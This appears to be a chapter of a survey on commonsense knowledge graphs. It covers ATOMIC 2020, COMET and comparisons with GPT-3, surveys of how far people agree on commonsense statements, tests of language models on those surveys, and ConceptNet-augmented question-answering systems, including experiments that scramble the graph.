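In 2020 Hwang and colleagues expanded the graph to 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. The nine original relations still account for 69% of the triples. Of the 14 others, seven describe objects and living things, and seven describe how events relate to each other. To learn what comes before and after an event, the team asked workers to write a three-sentence story with the event in the middle. They also collected ordinary and unusual uses of objects, such as holding popcorn in a popcorn bucket or wearing the bucket as a hat. The rest came from ConceptNet.

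The most original addition was HinderedBy, which records what could stop an event. The team rewrote "X adopts a cat" as "X wants to adopt a cat but can't" and asked workers for at least two reasons, such as that X is allergic to cats, there are no pet shops nearby or X's landlord doesn't allow pets. The graph has 106,658 HinderedBy triples.

Cyc handled exceptions with contexts, and ConceptNet usually leaves them out. The HinderedBy relation stores each exception as a separate entry, so a program that has X's allergy on record can use it to lower the estimated chance that X will get a cat.

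But a list of specific exceptions is a poor substitute for general rules. The ATOMIC 2020 instructions told workers not to give X's death as an obstacle, because it would prevent any goal. Cyc could have covered this with one rule, while ATOMIC 2020 would have needed to repeat it for thousands of events. Hindrances also have exceptions. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, "X can't read" is a plausible obstacle to writing stories, unless X has written stories before.

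*NovaCOMET* (West, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of ATOMIC 2020 at about $40,000, or three cents a triple, compared with roughly $40 for each of Cyc's assertions, which are often more general. That estimate may be too low. Hwang and colleagues paid $15 an hour on average, so $40,000 would buy about 2,700 hours of work. Even excluding the triples taken from ConceptNet, workers would have had to produce about seven usable triples a minute.

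### Comparing four graphs

Hwang and colleagues compared ATOMIC 2020 with ATOMIC, the commonsense part of ConceptNet and TransOMCS, a graph of 18.48 million triples that software had extracted from text. Zhang, Khashabi and colleagues (2020), in *TransOMCS*, describe the method, which works roughly like this:

1. Take a triple from ConceptNet, such as (bird, CapableOf, fly).
2. Find its words in a sentence that software has already analysed grammatically, such as "Birds fly".
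3. Record the grammatical pattern that connects them, here a subject and its verb.
4. Apply the pattern to millions of other sentences, so that "Dogs bark" produces (dog, CapableOf, bark).

The same pattern can cut a sentence short, turning "Humans have cells" into the useless triple (human, CapableOf, have). More than 2.2 million of the triples begin with "I", "you", "he", "we" or "they".

For the comparison, Hwang and colleagues drew 3,000 triples from each graph and put them into readable English. They recruited 173 workers who had passed a test. Three workers gave each triple one of four ratings: often true; sometimes true or likely; far-fetched or false; or meaningless. They could decline if they didn't know the subject. The team counted the first two ratings as acceptance and decided each triple by majority vote.

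| Graph | Accepted | Rejected | No judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 91.3% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| ConceptNet (commonsense part) | 88.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| ATOMIC | 88.5% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| TransOMCS | 41.7% | 53.4% | 4.9% |

ATOMIC 2020's lead over ATOMIC and ConceptNet is less certain than it appears. Its 91.3% acceptance rate equals the plain average of the rates for its 23 relations, so Causes, with 376 triples, counts as much as xAttr, with 148,194. Weighting each relation by its size lowers the figure to about 88.3%. The same weighting would barely change ATOMIC's figure, so a randomly chosen triple from ATOMIC 2020 is about as likely to be acceptable as one from ATOMIC.

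The rating question also affected the results. Judges accepted only 82.3% of ATOMIC 2020's uses for objects, compared with 96.3% of ConceptNet's. They had to say whether each use was true or likely, but some uses, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat, are merely possible.

TransOMCS did much worse than the others. Zhang and colleagues had reported higher accuracy, with 56% overall and 87% for the 1% of triples that their software rated most reliable. Hwang and colleagues found 65.3% for that top 1%. The earlier figures came from samples of only 100 triples, and the two teams may have sampled the relations in different proportions. Even at 41.7% accuracy, TransOMCS would contain over seven million acceptable triples, about six times as many as ATOMIC 2020, but they are difficult to tell apart from the rest.

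### Why accurate graphs have so little in common

Hwang and colleagues also checked how much of each graph appeared in the others. They ignored capitalization, punctuation and word endings, so "X eats breakfast" matched "eat breakfast".

| Share of triples from | Also in ATOMIC 2020 | Also in ConceptNet | Also in ATOMIC | Also in TransOMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 47.8% | – | 0.3% | 7.6% |
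| ATOMIC | 100% | 0.1% | – | 0.0% |
| TransOMCS | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% | – |
| ATOMIC 2020 | – | 8.9% | 60.1% | 1.3% |

ATOMIC 2020 contains much of ATOMIC and ConceptNet because its team copied triples from both. ATOMIC and ConceptNet share almost no triples with each other, though both are accurate. This comparison is more revealing because different people wrote the two separately.

Low overlap between two graphs is a sign of low coverage. Suppose there are 1,000 everyday facts, one graph contains 100 of them, and a second contains 50 chosen at random. About five of those 50, or 10%, should also be in the first graph, because the first graph covers 10% of all the facts. The share of the second graph that appears in the first can therefore be used to estimate the first graph's coverage, even when nobody knows how many facts there are.

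This would mean that ATOMIC covers 0.3% of common sense only if the two graphs were random samples of the same facts, and they are not. ATOMIC is mostly about social life and ConceptNet is mostly about objects, so they would overlap little even if each covered its own subject well. The comparison also misses shared facts that are worded differently. These two problems make coverage look lower than it is, while people's tendency to write down the same obvious facts makes it look higher.

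Other comparisons also found little overlap. TransOMCS uses ConceptNet's relations and is about 60 times the size of the ConceptNet portion in the test, but contains only 7.6% of that portion. Sap and colleagues had earlier matched ATOMIC's relations to ConceptNet's more loosely and found an overlap of 7% for what people want to do next and 0% for what people are like. Only a quarter of ATOMIC's events appeared in ConceptNet. The true coverage is unknown, but a program could rely on finding the fact it needs only if coverage were many times higher than these figures suggest.

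ATOMIC is also missing some links between its entries. Workers described what follows from a base event, but usually nobody asked what follows from their answers, so a chain of reasoning often stops after one step. *Dense-ATOMIC* (2022) used a trained model to predict missing links, which increased the number of triples about tenfold and the number of multi-step paths more than a hundredfold.

### COMET: a model that completes triples

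Bosselut and colleagues tried to overcome the coverage problem with COMET, which generates triples on request. COMET is a knowledge model, meaning a language model that has had further training on triples. The team began with the first version of OpenAI's GPT, which had already learned from a large amount of text. It then gave the model the first two parts of each triple and trained it to predict the third, word by word. Training adjusts the model's weights to make this quantity small:

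L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | all earlier words)

The sum runs over the words in the third part of the triple, and P is the probability the model gives to each correct word. For example, if the triple is (take a nap, Causes, have energy) and the model gives "have" a probability of 0.2 and then "energy" a probability of 0.1, L is about 3.9, using natural logarithms. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5, L falls to about 0.9.

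COMET can complete triples about things that the graph barely mentions. Its ConceptNet training data contained only one triple about mangoes, (mango, UsedFor, salsa). When prompted for what a mango is, COMET produced "fruit". A version with the same design but no earlier training on text produced "spice", which is plausible given only the salsa triple, so the better answer evidently came from the earlier training on text.

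When COMET gave only its best answer, judges accepted 91.7% of its completions for ConceptNet and 77.5% for ATOMIC. The ATOMIC rate was not far below the 86.2% for ATOMIC's human answers, but it fell to about 56% when COMET gave ten answers to each question. About 59% of the ConceptNet completions were new triples, although some only shortened existing ones. COMET's mistakes included placing dust in the fridge and giving "to be mean" as what someone who spoils another person rotten wants.

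### The 2020 contest with GPT-3

Hwang and colleagues then tested whether a graph was still useful as language models grew quickly. They compared versions of COMET with GPT-3, the largest language model they could test. Each model completed 5,000 triples about things and events that were absent from the training data, and workers judged the results the same way as in the comparison of graphs.

| Model | Number of weights | Triples it received | Accepted |
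|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | none | 36.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | five examples per relation, in the prompt | 73.0% |
| COMET, based on GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | full training set | 72.5% |
| COMET, based on BART | about 0.4 billion | full training set | 84.5% |

Judges accepted the best COMET's answers about 12 percentage points more often than GPT-3's, although COMET had less than 1/400 as many weights. Training on the graph made the biggest difference for unfamiliar kinds of questions. Judges accepted only 1.3% of GPT2-XL's answers about what might hinder an event, compared with 85% for the COMET based on BART. Training on ordinary text first also helped. When the team trained BART on the graph alone, judges accepted only 54.9% of its answers.

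COMET had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on over a million triples in the same style as the test, while GPT-3 was given five per relation. COMET may have learned facts from the graph, or it may mainly have learned how to answer. In *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two by training T5, a model with 11 billion weights, on three triples per relation, 69 in total. Judges accepted 75.7% of its answers, compared with 86.4% after training on the whole set. So few triples contain little knowledge of everyday life, so most of T5's knowledge must have come from the text it was trained on earlier. The weights that changed least were also in the layers that earlier research had linked to stored facts.

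Da and colleagues concluded that the triples mainly teach a model to express knowledge it already has. This seems right for large models. GPT2-XL reached only 40.1% with the same 69 triples and needed the full set to reach 72.5%. Smaller models may therefore get more of their knowledge from the graph, or may just need more examples to learn the format.

ChatGPT, a later general model than GPT-3, did not need training on the graph to do about as well as a smaller model that had it. In *CANDLE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), experts accepted 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers when it was given no examples and 81% when it was given five, compared with 76.5% for GPT2-XL with full training on ATOMIC 2020. With only 200 answers per system, these differences are too small to rank the models, and the test did not include the stronger COMET based on BART.

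### Graphs as training data

Hwang and colleagues argued that hand-built graphs will never cover all the situations a language program encounters. They still expected programs to look up facts in these graphs, but proposed judging a graph mainly by how well a language model can learn from it. On this view, builders should collect the kinds of knowledge that models struggle to express, with accurate examples of many different relations.

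The results for TransOMCS support the emphasis on accuracy. A COMET model trained on 5.4 million TransOMCS triples produced acceptable answers only 23.8% of the time. Each model had to complete triples from its own graph, so odd questions drawn from TransOMCS may explain part of this low score, but the amount of data clearly did not make up for its low quality.

The low overlap between graphs makes the argument about coverage convincing, but the proposed solution makes errors harder to correct than they are in written knowledge. Fixing a triple in the training data has no effect on the model's answers until someone retrains it, and even retraining may not change them. COMET answered that a mango is a fruit although no triple in its training data said so, so if that answer had been wrong, there would have been no entry to fix.

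Researchers have since used ATOMIC's questions to get knowledge out of language models. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021) introduced ATOMIC-10x, a successor written by a language model, and *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) used ATOMIC's relations to prompt a model for the unstated knowledge behind conversations. The workers' answers remain useful for training and testing. For example, *Sentence Splitter* (July 2026) used part of ATOMIC 2020 to test a new training method.

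## A survey of whether people agree with the entries

The accuracy figures for ATOMIC come from majority votes, which don't show how many people disagree. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania measured disagreement in a survey published in 2024, using some material from ConceptNet and ATOMIC.

### The survey and its score

In September 2022, 2,046 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, nearly all of them in the United States, each rated 50 statements drawn at random from a pool of 4,407. Each statement received about 23 ratings. Participants said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, reused these ratings and describe where the statements came from:

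| Source | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 581 | A ball is round |
| ATOMIC | 697 | If Max attracts Sam's attention then Sam feels curious about Max |
| People asked about a topic | 832 | 5 is a lot bigger than 1 |
| People asked to finish a sentence | 630 | If Alex sees a bat he will poke the bat |
| Aphorisms | 709 | A doctor and a farmer know more than a doctor alone |
| Political campaign emails | 668 | We should sign up for the mailing list |
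| News media | 290 | Children should not be taught to be ashamed of their own skin color |

Each statement gets a score made of two parts. If *p* is the share of raters who agree with it, then

consensus *c* = 2 × |*p* − 0.5|

Consensus is 0 when raters split evenly on an entry and 1 when they all agree or all disagree with it. Awareness is the share of raters who correctly predict the majority's answer. The score is the square root of their product, so it is high only when both are high.

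Of the 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 expected most others to agree:

- *c* = 2 × |19/22 − 0.5| = 0.73
- *a* = 21/22 = 0.95
- score = √(0.73 × 0.95) = 0.83

The score makes agreement look weaker than it is. A statement gets the median score of 0.70 if 80% of people agree with it and 82% expect the majority to agree. Scores for single statements are also imprecise. When 19 of 22 raters agree, the share of the population that agrees could be anywhere from about 67% to 95%, which puts consensus between 0.33 and 0.9. Averages over hundreds of statements are much more reliable.

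### What people agree about

Other online workers sorted the statements into types. On average, factual statements scored 9.4 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale. Statements about the physical world also scored higher than those about social life, and literal statements scored higher than figures of speech. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which gives a consensus of 0.14. According to *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides on the study by Liu (2024), statements about technology, natural science and geography scored high, while those about philosophy, social science and religion scored low.

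People also misjudge what others believe about some subjects. *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, from CSSLab, the Pennsylvania laboratory that ran the survey, reports that participants consistently overestimated how many people agreed with statements about religion, though their estimates for technical subjects were almost exactly right on average. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a separate study of what people mean by common words, found a larger error of this kind. Across most levels of actual agreement, participants guessed that about two thirds of the others would give the same answer as they did, even when almost nobody had. Open Mind Common Sense relied on people to recognise what everyone knows, and these results suggest that its volunteers often could not do this.

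Whiting and Watts also compared the sources. Liu writes that statements people gave when asked directly scored higher and differed systematically from the ones people use to support an argument. ConceptNet's entries probably scored higher than ATOMIC's, because many of them describe objects literally, while ATOMIC is mostly about social life. The team has released its data, so anyone can calculate the two averages.

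A low score for an ATOMIC entry would be hard to interpret. The team turned triples into sentences by replacing the variables with names, and some came out garbled, such as "max intends to to gain person's friendship". The sentences also state as fact what ATOMIC's workers had offered as likely, so someone who thinks Sam *might* feel curious about Max has to choose between yes and no.

### Few people share many answers

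Whiting and Watts also asked how large a group gives the same answers to a whole set of statements. They call this *pq* common sense, where a share *p* of people all give the same response to a share *q* of the statements.

Measuring how many statements a group of people agrees on requires everyone's answer to every statement, about 9 million in all. The survey had collected 102,300, or 1.1% of them. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* explains that the researchers trained a model to predict the rest from the characteristics of the people and the statements. They then searched for groups that agreed on 50 statements chosen to range from widely shared to disputed. About 8% of people gave the same responses to a quarter of the statements, and almost no one did so for half. Liu notes that Whiting and Watts thought even these figures were probably too high because their model tended to overestimate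 agreement.

These low numbers are compatible with strong agreement on each statement. Suppose 82% of people give the most common response to any one statement, and their responses to different statements are independent. Then about 8% of people (0.82¹³) would give the most common response to all of 13 statements, and less than 1% (0.82²⁵) would do so for all of 25. A knowledge base needs most people to accept each entry, even if no one group accepts them all, and *pq* common sense doesn't measure agreement on individual entries.

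### Thirty-five language models take the survey

In a 2026 study in PNAS Nexus, Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the same two questions. For a model or a person, consensus is the share of statements on which their own answer matches the human majority, and awareness is the share on which their prediction matches it. The score is again the square root of the product of the two. The median participant scored 79.4%.

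Twenty-five of the models scored below the human median when the team compared them with each participant on that person's 50 statements. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of participants. Here are some of the results:

| Model | Consensus | Awareness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| Mistral-Large | 80.4% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 78.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
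| Flan-T5-XXL | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 72.0% | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The others included Gemini Pro 1.0 and versions of Falcon, Gemma and Qwen2. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the newest, and most of the rest dated from 2023 or 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

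Surprisingly, Flan-T5-XXL, a small model from 2022, beat GPT-5, partly because the score rewards sharing the majority's opinions as well as knowing them. GPT-5 predicted the majority's answer nearly eight percentage points more often than it gave that answer itself. Some models also read the statements very strictly. When the team asked GPT-4o to explain its answers, it sometimes rejected "People open a window when they feel hot" because the statement is generally but not universally true.

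Scores also depended on the wording of the prompt. Adding an instruction that clarified the model's role in the survey raised GPT-4o's score from 75.2% to 81.3%, level with Mistral-Large, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 76.8% to 63.7%. Because one instruction changed the ranking this much, the ranking is weak evidence about which model knows more about everyday life.

The team also treated each model as a simulated population. If a model answered "yes" with a probability of 70%, they counted this as 70% of the population agreeing. They correlated the resulting scores for statements with the human scores. The best models reached a correlation of 0.43, and GPT-4o reached only 0.13. Many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for statements that divided people.

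For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the human participants into two random halves and scored the statements separately in each. The scores from the two halves correlated at 0.60, which Nguyen and colleagues take as a sign of how much people's beliefs vary. But each half had only about 12 ratings per statement, so chance had a large effect on the scores. With thousands of raters in each half, the correlation would be close to 1 however much people disagreed, because both halves would divide in nearly the same proportions on every statement.

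A correlation of 0.60 is also too low a target for the models, because it comes from comparing two halves of the sample, and the team compared the models with the full sample. A standard formula for combining two halves puts the reliability of the full sample's scores at 2 × 0.60 ÷ 1.60 = 0.75. A model that predicted the true level of agreement on every statement exactly would then correlate with the full sample at about √0.75, or 0.87.

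### Noise in the answer keys

Most tests of common sense assume each question has one correct answer, and results on them can differ sharply from results on the survey. GPT-4o scored 96.6% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test on which people score 91.7%, while Mistral-7B scored 77.6%. Mistral-7B scored higher on the survey, with 80.4% to GPT-4o's 75.2%.

*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) examined how much such answer keys depend on who writes them. In a laboratory setting, six annotators labelled 2,379 items about camping, travel abroad, bad weather and dental cleaning. Online, 244 paid workers judged whether 2,000 short sentences, such as "He drinks milk", were plausible, with five workers per sentence.

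The audit's measures come from research on how judges sentence criminals. Level noise is the spread between annotators' average answers, and it is high if some people say "plausible" much more readily than others. Pattern noise is meant to capture disagreement that depends on the item. The original formula uses the spread between the items' average answers, which is misleading here. If everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, the formula gives 0.49 although there is no disagreement.

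Kejriwal and colleagues therefore calculated the spread of answers within each item, and then how much that spread varies between items. Their version gives 0 in the example, but it would also give 0 if people disagreed equally about every item, so readers need to consider it together with the unexplained noise.

The audit found noise in both settings. The noise affected estimates of human performance by almost 10 percent in some cases, and ChatGPT's results by more than 4 percent. A difference of two or three points between systems may therefore depend on whose labels the test used. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier audits in which relabelling contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers.

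Noise in the answers includes mistakes as well as disagreement about common sense. A worker may misread a sentence or click the wrong button. No online worker in the audit saw the same sentence twice, so the answers can't be used to distinguish these mistakes from settled differences of opinion.

### Whether a shared base exists

Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own". The survey supports this for complete sets of beliefs, but it is much weaker evidence against a shared base of everyday facts, largely because of the statements it used.

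Of the 4,407 statements, 1,667 (38%) came from aphorisms, campaign emails and news media. Many of these were meant to persuade, and nobody needs to argue for what everyone already accepts. One statement in the pool predicted that a particular politician would be an effective leader. Raters classed 64% of all the statements as opinions. Asking people about such a pool shows whether they agree about what others present as common sense, while the builders of ConceptNet wanted facts such as "a ball is round".

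The choice of statements does not explain all of the disagreement, since facts scored only about nine points higher than opinions. Some of the rest must come from awkward wording and from having to answer yes or no to things that are only usually true. The survey probably also missed much of the most widely shared knowledge, because it drew on things people had stated and, as Lenat noted, people rarely state the most obvious facts. A shared base of knowledge most likely exists and consists mainly of plain facts about the physical world, but the survey can't show how large it is.

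### Storing degrees and communities

A knowledge base could record how many people accept each entry instead of treating it as true. For the statement about running a country, it would store 19 out of 22 for agreement and 21 out of 22 for expected agreement. A program could then rely on near-unanimous entries and treat the others with caution. A reader who objects to an entry could see whether most people share the objection before changing it.

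Some researchers already collect or publish graded judgments. *The plausibility machine commonsense (PMC) dataset* argues for ratings with more levels than "plausible" and "implausible". A knowledge base at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics gives each statement four scores, for how plausible, typical, remarkable and salient it is. But graded scores don't make a garbled statement meaningful. The institute's *property* page shows these scores, to ten decimal places, for the claim that Thomas Paine "was common sense significant".

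A single degree also doesn't show who disagrees. If 80% of people accept a statement, the other 20% may be scattered across the population or may all live in a region where the statement is false. Recording the community would distinguish the two cases. *Common to Whom?* found 132 questions on which each of five Indian regions had an internal consensus, and all five gave the same answer to only 52 of them. But many questions had no regional answer to store. Of the study's 515 questions, people in western India reached a consensus on 69% and people in eastern India on 54%.

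It is not obvious which communities to record. In the Pennsylvania survey, age, gender, income and politics had little effect on people's scores, while people who were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes scored higher. But groups with similar scores can still hold different beliefs. For example, Democrats and Republicans could each agree with the majority on 80% of statements but disagree with it on different ones. Researchers also can't easily find communities from the answers, because two participants who each rated 50 of 4,407 statements had, on average, only about half a statement in common.

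Recording both degrees and communities takes a lot of data, as a survey of everyday norms in 90 societies shows. In it, 25,422 people rated how appropriate 15 kinds of behaviour are in 10 situations, on a six-point scale. This produced a table of nearly 13,500 averages for just 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. The samples were mostly students, so even these figures describe only part of each society. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) used the table to test language models, with the result stated in its title.

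The same approach would be expensive for a large knowledge base. Collecting 23 ratings for each of ATOMIC 2020's 1.33 million triples would take about 31 million judgments for one community and about 153 million for five. Where people disagree on moral questions, the ratings would show how many hold each view, but someone would still have to decide which view a system should act on.

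## Question-answering systems that read ConceptNet

Starting in 2019, researchers connected ConceptNet to language models and measured how many more multiple-choice questions the combined systems got right than the language models alone. Most gains were a few percentage points. Later experiments showed that a system could sometimes keep nearly all of its gain after researchers turned ConceptNet's graph into nonsense.

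### A test made from the graph

Most of this work used CommonsenseQA, a set of 12,247 questions with five options each. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, describe how they built it from ConceptNet:

1. They removed vague relations such as RelatedTo, well-studied ones such as IsA, and concepts that were long or not in English. This left 236,208 triples with 22 relations.
2. They looked for sets of three triples with the same first concept and the same relation. For example, AtLocation links "river" to "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley".
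3. A paid worker wrote three questions about the river, each with a different one of these as its answer. The question for "bridge" asks where you can stand to see water falling without getting wet.
4. The worker added two more wrong options to each question, one from ConceptNet with the same relation to "river" and one of their own.
5. Two other workers tried each question, and the team kept it if at least one of them got it right.

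Each question in CommonsenseQA cost 33 cents to produce. ConceptNet's AtLocation relation produced 47% of the questions, and ten workers wrote more than 85% of the full set. People scored 88.9%, while BERT-Large, the best language model at the time, scored 55.9%. Random guessing would score 20%. The choice of wrong options made the test hard. With random concepts as the wrong options, BERT-Large scored 92.3%.

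This design favours systems that read ConceptNet. The right answer always has a link to a concept in the question, as do three of the wrong options. The fifth option, which the worker made up, usually has none. A program that rules out the unlinked option raises its chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25% without using the rest of the question.

The advantage could be large enough to matter for better systems. RoBERTa-Large, a language model used in many of the later experiments, gets about 31% of the questions wrong. If it chose all four wrong options equally often, it would pick the made-up one on nearly 8% of the questions, and the graph could prevent those mistakes. Accuracy would then rise by at most 8 points, because the system would still have to find the right answer among the other four options. No graph system tested with RoBERTa-Large gained that much.

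*Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 the test's public leaderboard no longer showed models based on ConceptNet. The paper doesn't give the reason, but the overlap between the test and the graph is a likely one.

### From question to score

A graph-augmented model is a neural model that also receives part of a knowledge graph as input. One of Feng and colleagues' examples is a question about where a child is likely to sit at a desk. The right answer is a schoolroom, and the wrong options include a library and an office building. A typical system handles it like this:

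1. **Find the concepts.** Software matches the words to entries in ConceptNet, here "child", "sit" and "desk" in the question and "schoolroom" in the option.
2. **Retrieve the links.** The program collects short paths between these concepts. One path runs from "child" through AtLocation to "classroom", and from there through Synonym to "schoolroom". The program repeats this for each option.
3. **Encode the text.** A language model turns the question and the option into a list of numbers, *s*.
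4. **Encode the graph.** A graph neural network gives each concept its own list of numbers and updates it in rounds, using the lists of the neighbouring concepts. After one round the numbers for "classroom" partly depend on "child", and after two rounds so do those for "schoolroom". The network then combines the lists into a single one, *g*.
5. **Score the option.** A small network turns *s* and *g* into a score ρ, and the program compares the scores of all five options.

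The probability the system gives to option *a* is

P(*a*) = exp(ρ(*a*)) ÷ Σ exp(ρ(*b*))

where the sum runs over the five options *b*. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the right answers. Nothing in this procedure makes the system use *g*. If the text alone gives "schoolroom" a high enough score, the system will answer correctly whatever the graph contains.

These systems first match words in the question to concepts in ConceptNet, and this step is crude. *KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about what sort of pain comes from sitting too close to the television. Simple matching picks out "sort" as a concept, along with "close", which could also mean "shut".

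The best-known systems differ mainly in how they encode the graph. KagNet processes every path of up to three links between a question concept and an answer concept, and learns attention weights, which set how much each path counts. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so Feng and colleagues designed MHGRN to pass information along whole paths without listing each one. *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) adds the question itself to the graph as an extra node, linked to the concepts it mentions. It also uses a language model to estimate how relevant each retrieved concept is, and keeps the top 200.

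### How much the graph added

The answers to the official test are secret, so researchers usually compared systems on 1,241 questions that Lin and colleagues had set aside from the public data:

| Language model | No graph | KagNet | MHGRN | QA-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 53.5% | 56.2% | 57.2% | – |
| BERT-Large | 55.4% | 57.2% | 60.6% | – |
| RoBERTa-Large | 68.7% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 73.4% |

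On the official test, KagNet raised BERT-Large's score from 56.7% to 58.9%, the best result at the time. But on another set of 1,221 questions, Lin and colleagues found that it raised RoBERTa-Large's score only from 77.47% to 77.56%, a difference of one question. QA-GNN's gain of 4.7 points is unlikely to be chance, since scores typically varied by less than one point between training runs. Replacing BERT-Large with RoBERTa-Large, without using a graph, added 13 points.

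Yasunaga and colleagues also found that QA-GNN handled negation better. One question was what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair. RoBERTa answered "hair brush", and QA-GNN correctly answered "art supply". When the researchers removed the "not", QA-GNN correctly switched to "hair brush". On all questions with negative words, QA-GNN scored 58.8%, compared with 54.2% for RoBERTa and 54.8% for MHGRN. It still failed on a double negative. The experiment shows that QA-GNN responds to changes in the question, but the researchers did not change the facts in the graph.

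These systems were also meant to explain their answers. Lin and colleagues argued that KagNet's attention weights make its inferences transparent because they show users which paths influenced the answer most. MHGRN can output its top-scoring path, such as the one from "child" to "schoolroom", as evidence for its answer. Such a path explains the answer only if the system would have answered differently without it.

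### KEAR: knowledge pasted in as text

*Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes KEAR, a system that drops the graph network. KEAR retrieves knowledge for each answer option and adds it to the question as ordinary text, so the language model processes everything together. The added text consists of a ConceptNet triple, Wiktionary definitions, and up to ten similar questions from the training data with their correct answers.

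If ConceptNet links the question concept directly to the option, KEAR uses that triple. Otherwise it takes the triples that start from the option and chooses the one with the highest value of

*w* × *N* ÷ *N*ᵣ

Here *w* is the triple's weight in ConceptNet, *N* is the number of triples that start from the option, and *N*ᵣ is how many of those have the same relation. Suppose an option has ten triples of weight 1. Eight use RelatedTo and one uses UsedFor. Each RelatedTo triple scores 1.25 and the UsedFor triple scores 10, so KEAR chooses the rarer and probably more informative relation.

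The researchers measured what each source contributed to three language models:

| Knowledge added | ELECTRA-Large | DeBERTa-XXLarge | DeBERTaV3-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| ConceptNet only | 85.2% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| Dictionary only | 83.8% | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Training questions only | 84.0% | 86.4% | 87.1% |
| All three | 88.7% | 90.8% | 91.2% |

ConceptNet alone added two to three points. Old exam questions, which contain no general knowledge base, helped the two DeBERTa models about as much. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from questions the team also used to choose its settings. On the official test, a single KEAR model scored 86.1%.

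A combination of 39 KEAR models that voted on each answer scored 89.4%, just above the human score of 88.9%. The human score comes from the majority vote of five workers on 100 questions. With so few questions, the true human score could be from about 81% to 94%, so KEAR's half-point lead is weak evidence that it outperforms people.

KEAR's published examples also suggest that it benefited from the way the test was made. In a question about what has a surface with many sides, the options are a tetrahedron, an object, a geometry problem, a lake and a triangle, and ConceptNet links "surface" to all of them except the triangle. Xu and colleagues wrote that the graph helps rule out the triangle because a triangle has no surface, but the retrieved triples don't state this. They only lack a link between the two. In their other example, about a treat a dog will enjoy, the only option without a link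 is "salad". In both cases the unlinked option is probably the one the question's writer made up. The comparison in the table adds or leaves out a whole source at a time, so it can't separate the effect of useful knowledge from the effect of this clue.

Xu and colleagues expected external knowledge to make decisions more transparent and to let people change a system's behaviour by editing entries.

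### Scrambling the graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested how much altering ConceptNet affects MHGRN and a simpler system. They trained each system with the real ConceptNet, froze its weights, altered the whole graph and tested the system again. They altered it in five ways:

- They swapped the relations of randomly chosen triples.
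- They replaced each relation with the least plausible one available.
- They redirected links to unrelated concepts.
- They deleted all but ten links.
- They trained a second program, by trial and error, to replace relations with implausible ones while keeping the system's accuracy high.

To measure the damage, they used software that rates how plausible triples are on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for the original graph was 0.94. The learned scrambling brought it down to 0.31 for CommonsenseQA and 0.25 for OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science that was not built from ConceptNet. These are MHGRN's scores on the two tests:

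| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| System without a graph | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Original ConceptNet | 57.2% | 68.0% |
| Learned scrambling | 55.5% | 67.7% |
| Relations swapped | 53.4% | 67.3% |
| Least plausible relations | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Links redirected | 52.2% | 67.0% |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% |

On OpenBookQA the contents of the graph made almost no difference. Deleting nearly everything in ConceptNet lowered MHGRN's score on the 500-question test by the equivalent of two correct answers. In a further check, the researchers replaced the graph's entire list of numbers, *g*, with zeros. MHGRN still scored 66.4%, so more than two thirds of its advantage over the system without a graph did not depend on any facts from the graph. One possible explanation is that training with the extra network attached changed how the language model learned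 the task.

On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the four simpler changes removed the whole gain, and replacing *g* with zeros removed almost all of it. MHGRN was therefore using something in ConceptNet. Swapping relations leaves every link in place, so the labels on the links must have mattered as well as the links. Yet MHGRN kept more than half of the gain after the learned scrambling, even though the scrambled labels make little sense to people.

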